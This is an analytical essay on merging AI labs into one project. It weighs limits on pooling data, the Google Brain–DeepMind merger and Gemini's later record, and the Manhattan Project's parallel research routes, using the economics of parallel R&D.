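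Most of this gain also requires more compute. Labs can train on the same text more than once, and in 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes work almost as well as fresh text. If a lab has enough compute to train on four times as many tokens as it owns, their formula makes its four passes equivalent to 3.7 times its data set in fresh text. A merged project that trained on the same number of tokens would go through the larger pool 1.6 times, equivalent to 4.0 times the original data set. The data term would then fall by only 2%. To get the full 24% reduction, the project would have to train on 2.5 times as many tokens, and the compute for that is already included in the earlier estimate of 0.9 years.

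The formula is also limited for judging a case like Cursor's because it counts tokens without regard to their content. If Cursor supplied 3 trillion tokens and the rest of the training data came to 30 trillion, D grew by 10% and the data term fell by less than 3%. An increase that small could matter only if the model learned skills from Cursor's records that it did not learn from the other text.

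In 2025, Devvrit Khatri, Lovish Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning scales. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, eventually levelling off. Since more compute on the same tasks eventually adds little, a merged project's larger collection of environments would help mainly if it let the model practise new skills.

Environments also become less useful as models improve. If a model succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and success scores 1 and failure 0, the variance of its scores is *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is a rough measure of how much the model can learn from the task, because training works by comparing good attempts with bad ones. It is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.05 for one it solves 95% of the time. A weaker lab's environments would often be too easy for the merged project's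 best model, and even those that were hard enough would be useful only until the model mastered them.

### Obstacles to combining the data

A lab doesn't always have the right to transfer the data it holds. Publishers' licences may forbid a transfer to another company without consent, or let the publisher withdraw if the lab changes hands, just as OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI withdraw if Cursor changed hands. A merged project might have to negotiate again for text that each lab had already paid for.

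Privacy law restricts the use of chatbot conversations, which are full of personal information. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose generally cannot use it for an incompatible one. Someone who agreed to let OpenAI use their conversations to improve ChatGPT has not obviously agreed to let a government train its AI on them. California lets a buyer receive customers' data in a merger, but the buyer must notify the customers before using it in a materially different way.

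The most valuable records are often the hardest to use. Companies pay for AI agents to work on their code, contracts and accounts, but OpenAI and Anthropic promise business customers that they won't train on such data by default. Cursor's privacy mode offers much the same protection. After the April announcement, Futurum warned that Cursor's data arrangements with business customers were open to renegotiation. Congress could override many contracts between American companies, perhaps with compensation, but it could not override European law or force customers to keep sending their work to a project that had broken its promises.

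Human-feedback data also poses a technical problem, because labs give their raters different guidelines. Suppose one lab prefers short answers and its raters choose the shorter of two answers 80% of the time, while another lab's raters choose it only 30% of the time. Labs commonly convert such choices into a reward with the formula ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer an answer. The first lab's model gets an extra reward of 1.39 for being short, and the second lab's model gets a penalty of 0.85. If the project mixes equal amounts of both labs' data, *p* is 55% and the reward is only 0.20, so the model learns little about length. The project could label each judgement with the guideline behind it, but the data would then be split into two smaller sets again wherever the labs disagreed.

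Feedback also becomes outdated, because raters judge a particular model's answers and newer models make different mistakes. Much of a merged project's archive would be corrections of errors that its best model no longer makes.

### Synthetic data

Labs increasingly get around a shortage of data by having models write it, which would make each lab's private records less important. Grok 4.6, from the same partnership, had a longer period of extra training than Grok 4.5, partly on model-generated material about reasoning and advanced technical concepts, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*. The team then had Grok 4.5 rewrite the worked examples that the new model would imitate, and used automated checks to remove the bad ones. Grok 4.6 gained five points on the index in five weeks, though some of that gain came from its improved training recipe.

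This works best when a program can check the answer. A model that solves a hard problem 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). The lab can then train on the successful attempt without involving a customer. Models can also help write the problems. For Grok 4.5, Cursor's engineers specified a task and a way to check it, then left large groups of agents to build the environment. Doing the same work by hand would have taken hundreds of engineers months.

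Synthetic data can't replace everything in users' records. A program can check whether code runs but not whether it is what the programmer wanted, which the programmer shows directly by keeping or deleting it. Grok 4.6 also learned from examples written by a model that had trained on Cursor's data, so its success doesn't prove that SpaceX could have done without that data. But a lab needs far fewer user records if it can train one model on them and have that model generate the rest of the examples. Generating them takes inference compute, so as synthetic data improves, the benefit of pooling data becomes harder to separate from the benefit of pooling chips.

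## Joining two AI labs: Google Brain and DeepMind

Google's merger of Google Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 is a closer precedent for a government project than SpaceX and Cursor, which each had something the other lacked. Google Brain and DeepMind were both leading AI labs with overlapping work, and Google merged them to make faster progress.

### Two labs with one owner

Google Brain was part of Google's research division in Mountain View, California. Researchers there helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. Brain also worked on ways to train models to the same standard with less compute. Modern Descartes' *Why did Google Brain exist?* points out that the savings paid for this work.

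DeepMind was more independent and largely ran itself after Google bought it in 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded it in London in 2010. It was best known for AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023), people at Google generally saw DeepMind as a place for ideas that might have no direct use in products. Until 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, counted it among its "Other Bets".

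By 2022 both labs were training large language models, but they coordinated poorly. In March, DeepMind published evidence that developers were making their models too large and training them on too little text, and recommended about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Less than a week later, Google announced PaLM, a model from Brain's side of the company with 540 billion parameters, trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. By DeepMind's rule, Google would have gotten a better model by using the same compute to train about 145 billion parameters on 2.9 trillion tokens. DeepMind published its finding too late to help PaLM, but a single lab would probably have known of it earlier.

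The two labs also competed for chips. According to tianpan.co (2026), a blog that summarises Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, when DeepMind researchers questioned Brain's methods at a 2018 conference, a Brain scientist accused them of "hogging all of our goddamn compute". The blog also reports that the labs often duplicated each other's work without knowing it.

### Why Google merged them

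OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google had nothing as good on the market. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced the merger on April 20, 2023, and said that one team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Hassabis, who was to run the new lab, told staff that they needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and make decisions more simply (Google DeepMind (2023)).

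Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, had already argued for the merger in a half-page memo. He recalled in an interview (*Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, transcribed by The Transcript Desk) that Google was splitting its best ideas and its compute among teams that barely collaborated. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that even Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects.

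Epoch AI's estimates of training compute suggest that this was only partly true. Epoch estimates that the largest version of Gemini 1.0, the merged lab's first model, used about 5e25 FLOP, compared with 2e25 for GPT-4, so half of Gemini's compute would have been enough to match GPT-4's training run. Google could have paid for two training runs the size of GPT-4's, but the models would have come out about a year after GPT-4, and Google wanted to beat it.

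If Google Brain and DeepMind had equal shares of the compute, pooling it doubled the largest training run either could do. That equals six months of growth at the fourfold annual rate used earlier, a little over half of what pooling the five American labs' compute would give.

### How Google joined the labs

Google Brain and DeepMind were already working together on Gemini, a project with a clear goal, before they merged. Oriol Vinyals, one of its technical leaders, dates the start to early 2023, and The Information first reported on the project in March. The two teams needed a "truce" to start it, according to The Information's *Google Delays Release of Gemini AI That Aims to Compete With OpenAI*.

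Two teams training one model have to use the same training codebase, so at least one of them must give up tools it knows well. Settings that worked in the old software, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, may need retesting. The Information reported that Google Brain and DeepMind had "distinct cultures and code" and had to reconcile both.

The two labs' software differed less than that of most rivals would. Both labs already wrote much of their research code in JAX, a Google library for running calculations on AI chips, though each had built its own tools on top. Google trained Gemini 1.0 with JAX and Pathways, a Google system that lets one program control a very large number of chips, according to the model's technical report. Google has not explained how it chose between the labs' other tools. But it released the model 230 days after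 the merger, and training and testing take months, so the choice can't have delayed the project for long.

**Sharing code and data.** Mallaby thinks the merger succeeded largely because of a method Hassabis had brought from the video game industry, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). DeepMind let researchers explore freely until an idea looked ready, then formed a "strike team", which stopped exploring and worked in one shared codebase towards a fixed goal. DeepMind had built AlphaGo and AlphaFold this way, while Brain had no equivalent. Google has not published when each lab's researchers gained access to the other's code and data. It did not need another company's permission to give them access, so it avoided most of the legal obstacles that a merger of rivals would face.

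**Allocating chips.** The merger ended the competition for chips between Brain and DeepMind, but other parts of Google wanted them too. *Building for our AI future* (Pichai, April 2024) said that Google had joined its AI infrastructure teams, partly for "smarter compute allocation". Teams were still competing for chips more than two years later. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026) reports tension between DeepMind and Google's cloud division over scarce TPUs. Two of Cai's sources said that a shortage of compute and disagreements among Gemini's many leaders had also left less compute for important areas such as coding.

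**Deciding who is in charge.** Google formally settled who was in charge on the first day. Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Dean became Google's chief scientist, with no large teams to manage. But Hassabis handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after the project began. Dean and Vinyals were its original technical leaders. Noam Shazeer, an inventor of the transformer, later joined them, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, gradually became the main decision-maker.

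Hassabis also did not control the products. The Information reported that after Gemini's chatbot embarrassed Google in early 2024, he told staff that they built the technology but others at Google released it to users. Kavukcuoglu did not get the final say over DeepMind's major decisions until August 2026.

**Ending competing projects.** Google ended its competing projects gradually. It launched PaLM 2 three weeks after the merger and used it in its chatbot, Bard, until Gemini was ready. Some teams in Google Research kept building their own models until April 2024, when Pichai moved all such work into Google DeepMind. The team behind the Gemini chatbot moved there from the search division that October. In *Google Fixes AI Structural Flaw*, Peers considered the earlier separation a flaw that had held Google back against OpenAI. The teams that provide Gemini to outside programmers joined in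 January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *AI teams merged into Google's DeepMind for faster progress*.

| Step | Time after the merger |
|---|---|
| One codebase for Gemini | Less than 8 months |
| Other model-building teams join | 12 months |
| Chatbot team joins | 18 months |
| Teams serving outside programmers join | 21 months |
| One executive has the final say | 39 months |
| Agreement on how to share chips | Still in dispute after 39 months |

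The technical work was the quickest part of the merger, at least for labs that already had the same chips and much of the same software. The arguments over authority and resources took far longer, even though one chief executive had the power to settle them.

After the merger, Google delayed Gemini for some cloud customers from November 2023 to the first quarter of 2024. The Information attributes this to the difficulty of matching GPT-4 and Google's wish to improve its own products first. If the merger caused the whole delay, it offset a few months of the half-year that Google gained from pooling its chips.

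### Gemini's record

| Date | Model | Months since the merger | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | 7 | Close to GPT-4 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | First on LMArena |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | 31 | Briefly ahead of all rivals |
| August 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 39 | Behind five or six other developers |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 | 42 | "The new #1" at Artificial Analysis |

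Google presented Gemini 1.0 as a return to the lead. *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* (Albergotti, 2023) reports Google's claim that the model beat all others on 30 of 32 benchmarks. Its most prominent result was 90.0% on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, where GPT-4 had 86.4%. But Google had let Gemini make 32 attempts at each question and combine them, while GPT-4's score came from a simpler method, with which Gemini scored 83.7%. The largest version also did not reach the public until February 2024, 11 months after GPT-4.

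Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first clear success. It debuted about 40 points ahead of the next model on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. A 40-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. Gemini 3 then did well enough that OpenAI declared a "code red", as Google had after ChatGPT's release.

The lead did not last. Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had not released it by early August. Three DeepMind engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding enough, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). One traced the mistake to summer 2025, when Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. By August, Google's best released model was the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Artificial Analysis ranked below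 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

Google's user count was a poor guide to any of this. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026) reported that 900 million people regularly used Gemini, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The count kept growing while the flagship model was late, because Google can put Gemini into products that people already use.

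On August 5, Hassabis gave up running the lab to become its chair, and Kavukcuoglu took over. Dean announced the same day that he was leaving to start a company. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* concluded that DeepMind was "no longer a frontier lab", citing departures from its reinforcement learning teams and poor use of compute. But Gemini 4 came out in the autumn, and in October, less than three months after that article, Artificial Analysis announced that one version, Gemini 4 Carbon, was "the new #1".

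The new management deserves little of the credit for Gemini 4. Google said it was already training the model before the management changed, and Hassabis praised the model's progress in his farewell memo, which Google published in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis).

### Did the merger bring Google back to the front?

Supporters of consolidation can point out that Google was behind when it merged the labs and had the top model on LMArena about two years later. Hassabis attributes Google's faster pace to combining Brain's compute with DeepMind's research culture and to working more like a start-up, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026).

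But two years is not especially fast. Elon Musk announced xAI in July 2023, three months after Google's merger. xAI started with no models or data centres, and took first place on LMArena with Grok 3 in February 2025, a month before Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic also rose from far behind to the top of Epoch AI's index without merging. Google had two of the world's best labs, its own chips and the profits from its search business, so it might well have caught up by 2025 without the merger.

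Other changes at Google after ChatGPT would have helped Brain and DeepMind even as separate labs. Google co-founder Sergey Brin came out of retirement to work on Gemini. Google spent far more on data centres, and in 2024 it paid about $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI that brought Shazeer back. Like other labs, it also learned from OpenAI's o1.

The swings in Google's position are even stronger evidence that other things mattered more than the merger. Between November 2025 and October 2026, Google fell from first to sixth or seventh and then returned to first, all as a single merged lab. Choices about what to work on, such as the neglect of coding, evidently moved it several places.

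The effect of a merger this size would be hard to detect in Gemini's record against swings like that. Pooling the chips gave a one-time gain of about six months. For research, the earlier formula for merging labs, with λ at 0.5, gives a 15% faster pace if Brain and DeepMind already shared half of what they knew. Over the 31 months to Gemini 3, that adds up to less than five months of extra progress in methods.

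Nobody can observe how Google Brain and DeepMind would have done as separate labs after 2023, and no similar company kept two such labs apart for comparison. Each would have had less compute and might have repeated the other's work. But one of them might also have started work on coding earlier, or the two might have pushed each other harder.

### What it cost in staff and variety

The opposing view is that consolidation reduced the freedom of Google's researchers and eventually drove some of them to leave. PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* summarises early complaints from Bloomberg Businessweek's 2024 interviews with about two dozen employees. Some researchers disliked having to follow guidelines from above, and two sources described growing fatigue. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind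 merger* relays reports that Hassabis was unhappy too, that tensions remained between the teams, and that he had reorganised the lab to restore the importance of pure research.

Many well-known researchers have since left. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, left in January 2026 to start a company because he thought language models could not take AI beyond what humans already know. In a single week in June, Shazeer joined OpenAI and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, joined Anthropic. When Dean left in August, Vinyals and two of Google's most senior engineers left with him. One major departure can set off others (Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026)). Low morale may also have slowed the work, since some people at the company partly blamed it for the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)).

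It is hard to say how many of these people left because of the merger. Nolan's sources mention generous offers from rivals, 60-hour weeks, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. At least one safety researcher resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon. Google also lost researchers before the merger, including Shazeer, who first left in 2021 because the company would not release his chatbot. According to tianpan.co, 16 former DeepMind researchers helped found companies in the year after ChatGPT came out, up from seven the year before. But Google didn't announce the merger until nearly five months after ChatGPT's release.

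Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* reports that Google says Hassabis's move and Dean's were unconnected. Google will invest in Dean's company and collaborate with it on research, so it keeps some access to the work done there.

The evidence on whether the merger narrowed the lab's research is mixed. After the merger, managers judged projects partly by how useful they were to Gemini, and Google became stricter about what researchers could publish. Yet Cai reports that the merged lab still pursued a wider range of research than its rivals. Staff under some of the leaders who left in August 2026 had been unusually free to work on projects unrelated to Gemini. Those projects came into doubt only when those leaders left, more than three years after the merger.

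Google's failure on coding is the best example of the harm a loss of variety could do. The lab had one main model and one set of priorities, so when it underrated coding, Google had no second lab to correct the mistake. Google learned what it had missed from the success of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had bet on coding. If all the American labs had been in one project, only foreign labs could have exposed the mistake.

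However, having two labs did not protect Google from a similar mistake in 2022. Both labs had capable language models, but neither released a chatbot. DeepMind doubted that chatbots were the way to AGI, while managers in California worried that false answers would damage Google's reputation. Two labs with the same owner are less varied than two companies, since the owner can hold both back for the same reason. Google therefore probably reduced variety less by merging its labs than a government would by merging OpenAI with Anthropic.

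### Why rivals would be harder to merge

Google owned both labs before it merged them, so it did not have to agree a price, win over another company's shareholders or renegotiate contracts with customers and suppliers. Staff at both labs already held shares in the same parent company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, employees hold shares in their own firms, often worth a great deal, and a government would have to replace that wealth or lose many of them.

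Brain and DeepMind also both used TPUs, whereas the five American labs use at least four families of chips. Each of the five has its own training codebase, so if the project chose one, four labs would have to give up theirs, compared with one of two at Google. The project could keep several codebases, but then its researchers could not easily combine their methods in one model.

The leading labs would also be stronger rivals than Brain and DeepMind were. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after disagreeing with its leaders, and Musk has sued OpenAI. Brain and DeepMind resented each other's share of the chips, but Dean had known many of DeepMind's researchers since he helped to assess the lab before Google bought it. Google still needed three years to settle who was in charge of two friendly labs. A project that merged five labs would disappoint more leaders, and it might have no one with authority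 over all of them, as Pichai had at Google.

A merger of rivals might be easier in some ways. Brain and DeepMind had to work across an eight-hour time difference, which Dean called "never a recipe for easy collaboration", while most of the American labs' researchers work in or near San Francisco. Fewer researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to change fields, because the two labs already train similar models for similar customers. At DeepMind, many people who had joined to study biology, physics or games then had to help build a chatbot.

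Software may be less of an obstacle too. In 2023, engineers had to translate code from one lab's system to another's largely by hand. AI agents can now do much of that work and check the translation by comparing the old and new versions' results on the same data. They help much less with the disputes over chips and authority, which took Google the longest to resolve.

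## Parallel research paths: the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the project that supporters of a merger cite most often. It was a single government organisation, but it paid for several competing methods at once. That counts against critics' expectation that one management would back fewer approaches than several rival labs would. Gibbons notes that the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025.

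### Five routes to bomb material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when hit by neutrons, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. By 1941, physicists had two candidates. One was uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so engineers would have to separate the two using a weight difference of about 1%. The other was plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Plutonium is a different element, so it can be separated from uranium chemically, but nobody had yet built a working reactor.

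*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history, describes four ways of separating uranium as well as the plutonium route. The costs below cover spending through 1945 and come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

| Method | How it works | What became of it | Cost of the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | A magnet bends the path of lighter atoms more sharply | Y-12 plant, Tennessee | $478 million |
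| Gaseous diffusion | Lighter molecules pass more readily through a porous barrier | K-25 plant, Tennessee | $512 million |
| Thermal diffusion | Lighter molecules gather near the hot wall of a pipe | Rejected in 1940, built in 1944 as S-50, Tennessee | $16 million |
| Centrifuge | Heavier molecules move to the wall of a spinning cylinder | Dropped in November 1942 | None built |
| Reactor | Neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium | Hanford, Washington State | $390 million |

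The experts' favourite method kept changing. In July 1941, a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other four methods. By December, according to Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011), the Americans thought gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge were the best options. A year later, the electromagnetic method was in the lead, vibration was breaking the centrifuge's parts, and the gaseous diffusion team had still not produced any uranium-235.

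### The decisions of 1942

On May 23, 1942, the scientists in charge compared the four methods other than thermal diffusion. They could not identify a front-runner, so they recommended moving all four towards full production. Planners expected each method to cost about $100 million, Scherer writes.

General Leslie Groves took command in September and wanted to shorten the list by the end of the year. In October, James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the programme's leading administrators, called the centrifuge the "weakest horse", and the project cancelled it on November 12. The centrifuge's supporters put up a long and bitter fight, according to the Nuclear Museum.

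The other three methods narrowly survived. During the autumn, the scientific committee considered backing only the electromagnetic method, but Conant talked its members out of it. A few weeks later, a review committee under the chemical engineer Warren Lewis wanted to put gaseous diffusion first and build only a small electromagnetic plant, because its members doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce a militarily useful amount of uranium. Conant objected again, and the two sides compromised. President Roosevelt approved the programme on December 28. The report he received itemised $500 million of spending, but the project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war.

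Either proposal could have badly set back the project. Relying only on the electromagnetic method would have left the United States without plutonium, which it used in two of its first three bombs. If it had built only a small electromagnetic plant, it would have struggled to produce enough enriched uranium for the other bomb, which it dropped on Hiroshima. The project kept plutonium and a larger electromagnetic plant partly because one senior adviser argued for them, so the final list of plants makes single management look safer than it was.

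### How the plants worked in series

None of the uranium plants worked as planned. Groves had skipped the pilot plants to save time, and in December 1943 he had to shut down the first section of Y-12 because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had short-circuited its magnets. K-25 still had no usable barrier. Groves gave up on making weapon-grade uranium there and decided to use K-25's output as feed for Y-12.

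The project got the method it was missing, thermal diffusion, from outside. The government's uranium committee had rejected the method in 1940, but its inventor, Philip Abelson, had continued working on it with support from the Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb programme. In April 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, told Groves that Abelson was building a plant in Philadelphia. Groves ordered a much larger copy, with 2,142 columns instead of 100, and gave the contractor 90 days to get it running. The copy cost less than the project was spending every five days. Groves later wrote that he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant if he had understood what the method could do.

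By the summer of 1945, the three plants were working in series. S-50 raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% to about 0.9%, K-25 raised it to as much as 23%, and Y-12 took it above 80%. Y-12's electromagnetic machines could sort only a limited number of atoms a second, so they collected about 32 times as much uranium-235 when it made up 23% of the atoms going in instead of 0.7%.

Both sides of the merger debate can use this history. Groves could combine three half-successful methods because he controlled all three plants, while rival companies would have had to negotiate. But one of the three methods existed only because a separate organisation, with its own budget, kept working on an idea the main programme had rejected.

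The centrifuge had a similar fate after the war. The United States relied on gaseous diffusion for decades, while engineers in the Soviet Union, including the captured Austrian Gernot Zippe, made the centrifuge work in the 1950s. The centrifuge uses far less electricity than gaseous diffusion and now produces nearly all the world's enriched uranium. Groves was probably right to drop it given the urgency of the war, but the dominant programme was slow to return to it.

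### The plutonium gun and implosion

Los Alamos also needed a way to set off the bomb. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of material into another, so that together they were large enough for a runaway chain reaction. If a stray neutron starts the reaction before the pieces fully meet, they melt and the bomb fizzles. Plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-240, which releases stray neutrons on its own. In 1944, Los Alamos received the first samples from the Tennessee test reactor and found that they released far too many neutrons for a gun to work. It abandoned the plutonium gun on July 17.

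The alternative was implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides, much faster than a gun could bring two pieces together. Seth Neddermeyer had been testing the idea with little attention, because the head of weapons engineering gave it low priority. In late 1943, the mathematician John von Neumann visited and suggested that faster, more even compression would allow a bomb to use less plutonium, and less pure plutonium. Oppenheimer then assigned the explosives expert George Kistiakowsky to the problem. After the gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganised the laboratory around implosion, and his staff tested an implosion bomb almost a year later, on July 16, 1945.

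Los Alamos thus had implosion ready as a replacement under the same director, although the laboratory had neglected it. If nobody had worked on implosion before the gun failed, the laboratory would have lost more than half a year of serious research.

In hindsight, the project overspent on alternatives. The plutonium route, including its pilot plant, cost about $417 million and produced the first nuclear explosion. The rest of the Tennessee complex cost almost three times as much and mainly served the uranium bomb that the United States dropped three weeks later. But in July 1944 it looked as if plutonium might be useless, and the uranium plants were the only fallback.

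### When parallel paths pay

Economists at RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, worked out the theory of parallel research paths after the war. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) concluded that parallel paths make most sense when a project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the full system. The Manhattan Project met only the first two conditions, since it built full-scale plants for its rival methods. It could justify the expense only because, as Groves told his scientists, time was worth more than money.

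In 1961, Nelson published an example about a new fighter aircraft, which Scherer reproduces. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months, and a 60% chance of being a poor one, which needs another $100 million and 50 months. With two prototypes, the chance that at least one is good rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64%. The expected cost is then

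2 × $10 million + 0.64 × $50 million + 0.36 × $100 million = $88 million

compared with $90 million for a single prototype. The second prototype more than pays for itself and also saves seven months. Scherer objected that Nelson had ignored a cheaper option, which is to test one design at a time and start another only if the last was poor. The last column of the table adds $1 million for each month the aircraft takes.

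| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost including time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three prototypes, one after another | $80 million | 66 months | $146 million |
| One prototype | $90 million | 58 months | $148 million |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months | $139 million |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months | $137 million |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months | $140 million |

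Testing approaches one at a time is cheapest if there is no hurry. If each month of delay costs $1 million, testing three at once is best, and the best number rises as delay becomes more expensive.

In a merger, the budget is roughly fixed and the issue is how to divide it. Suppose four labs each try a different approach to the same problem, and each approach takes four years on average. If the times follow an exponential distribution, a lab's chance of succeeding in the next month is the same however long it has been trying. Each lab succeeds at a rate of one-quarter per year. The four rates add up to one per year, so the first success comes after one year on average.

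A merged project could instead spend all four labs' budgets on one approach. If fourfold effort doubles its speed, as it would with the exponent λ of 0.5 used earlier for research labour, the project takes two years, one year longer than the parallel paths. But if the labs' approaches are so alike that they all succeed or fail together, having four is no better than having one. The labs then take four years, twice as long as the concentrated project.

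Between these extremes, suppose the four labs try *m* approaches in total, and labs trying the same approach gain nothing from each other. The separate labs take 4/*m* years to reach the first success. A merged project that divides its budget equally among *m* approaches takes 2/√*m* years.

| Different approaches tried | Four separate labs | One merged project |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 years | 1.0 years |
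| 3 | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 | 4.0 years | 2.0 years |

If both try the same number of approaches, the merged project is at least as fast as separate labs, because it puts duplicated effort to better use. Separate labs can be faster only by trying more approaches. For instance, if they would try four approaches and the project only two, merging delays success by about five months. If they would try only two, the project can drop one of them and still finish just as soon.

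The exponential assumption favours parallel paths because it gives every approach some chance of a very early success. If each approach instead took between three and five years, with all times in that range equally likely, the fastest of four would still take 3.4 years on average, while doubling the speed of a single approach would cut its average to two years. This second assumption fits large, predictable engineering jobs better. But both calculations assume that every approach works eventually. The plutonium gun would never have worked with reactor plutonium, so quadrupling the effort on it would have wasted the extra resources.

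### Why rivals may choose similar approaches

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) concluded in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* that competitors tend to choose research projects that are too similar, because the winner takes most of the reward.

For example, suppose two labs both use a mainstream approach that has a 50% chance of working, so they succeed or fail together. If the second lab instead tried an unusual approach with an independent 30% chance, the chance that at least one lab succeeds would rise from 50% to 65%. But if the labs split the prize whenever both succeed, switching would lower the second lab's expected share from 25% to 22.5%, so it stays with the mainstream approach. A single project whose only goal was to solve the problem would try both.

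This bias arises only if the unusual approach is less promising or more expensive. If it also had a 50% chance of success, the second lab's expected share would rise to 37.5%, and the lab would choose it without encouragement. *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) accordingly found that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake.

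So a merged project has a better reason to diversify than rivals do, but it may not diversify. *The road not taken* models a merger and finds that it reduces both duplicated research and the variety of projects that firms develop. If the same holds for AI labs, supporters and critics of a merger are each right about one effect, and the net result depends on which is larger.

Closer contact between researchers could reduce the variety of approaches they try. Mandler (2011) argues that scientists who pick the project with the highest expected value tend to choose small variations on existing work over new lines of research that would eventually lead to more progress. Less communication can help, because people who don't know what everyone else has found are more likely to start somewhere new. Sharing every lab's results would keep a merged project from repeating failures, but it could also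 draw all its researchers towards whichever approach looked best at the time.

### The bets AI labs have made

The best-known case of AI labs pursuing different approaches is OpenAI's early commitment to scaling language models. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law in which a language model's loss falls by about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. That May, OpenAI presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of the usual design. DeepMind had concentrated on games and protein structure and did not publish a language model of comparable size until December 2021.

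Google had invented the transformer and had far more computing power than OpenAI. Training GPT-3 probably cost only a few million dollars, so Google could have afforded several such models. David Luan, who worked at OpenAI before joining Google, said in a 2024 interview that Google Brain gave its researchers credits to spend on chips. Anyone who wanted a giant training run had to persuade many colleagues to give up their credits. The lab funded many research paths but had trouble concentrating enough compute on any one of them.

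This complicates the critics' argument, since Google's problem was not a director who imposed one idea. But it also weakens the supporters' claim that a bigger pool of compute leads to better bets, because the winning bet came from a much smaller organisation whose leaders believed in it. Separate labs can each concentrate on their own idea while the industry as a whole tries several.

A single lab can also pursue more than one approach at once. In 2024, OpenAI tried both of the main ways to improve its models by training GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, and teaching o1 to reason. Reasoning proved more productive, much as implosion replaced the gun design. But OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021 to focus on work it thought more promising, while Google kept working on robots.

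### How similar the labs are now

A merger appears to put less variety in research approaches at risk in 2026 than it would have in 2020. All the leading labs now pretrain large transformers and then use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason and to work as agents. Other labs followed o1 with similar models within months, and OpenAI and Anthropic twice solved the same problem this autumn.

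Their models also make similar mistakes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared several hundred language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If the questions have four options, unrelated mistakes would match about a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. But some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so this isn't direct evidence that the labs' training methods are alike.

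The labs still differ in their priorities and the details of their methods. Anthropic bet on coding before Google did, and kept improving at pretraining while OpenAI stalled. These differences mattered a lot, but they are variations on one approach. Yann LeCun and David Silver, who doubt that approach, now have their own companies. Merging the big labs would not end their work unless the government also took chips or staff from LeCun's and Silver's companies.

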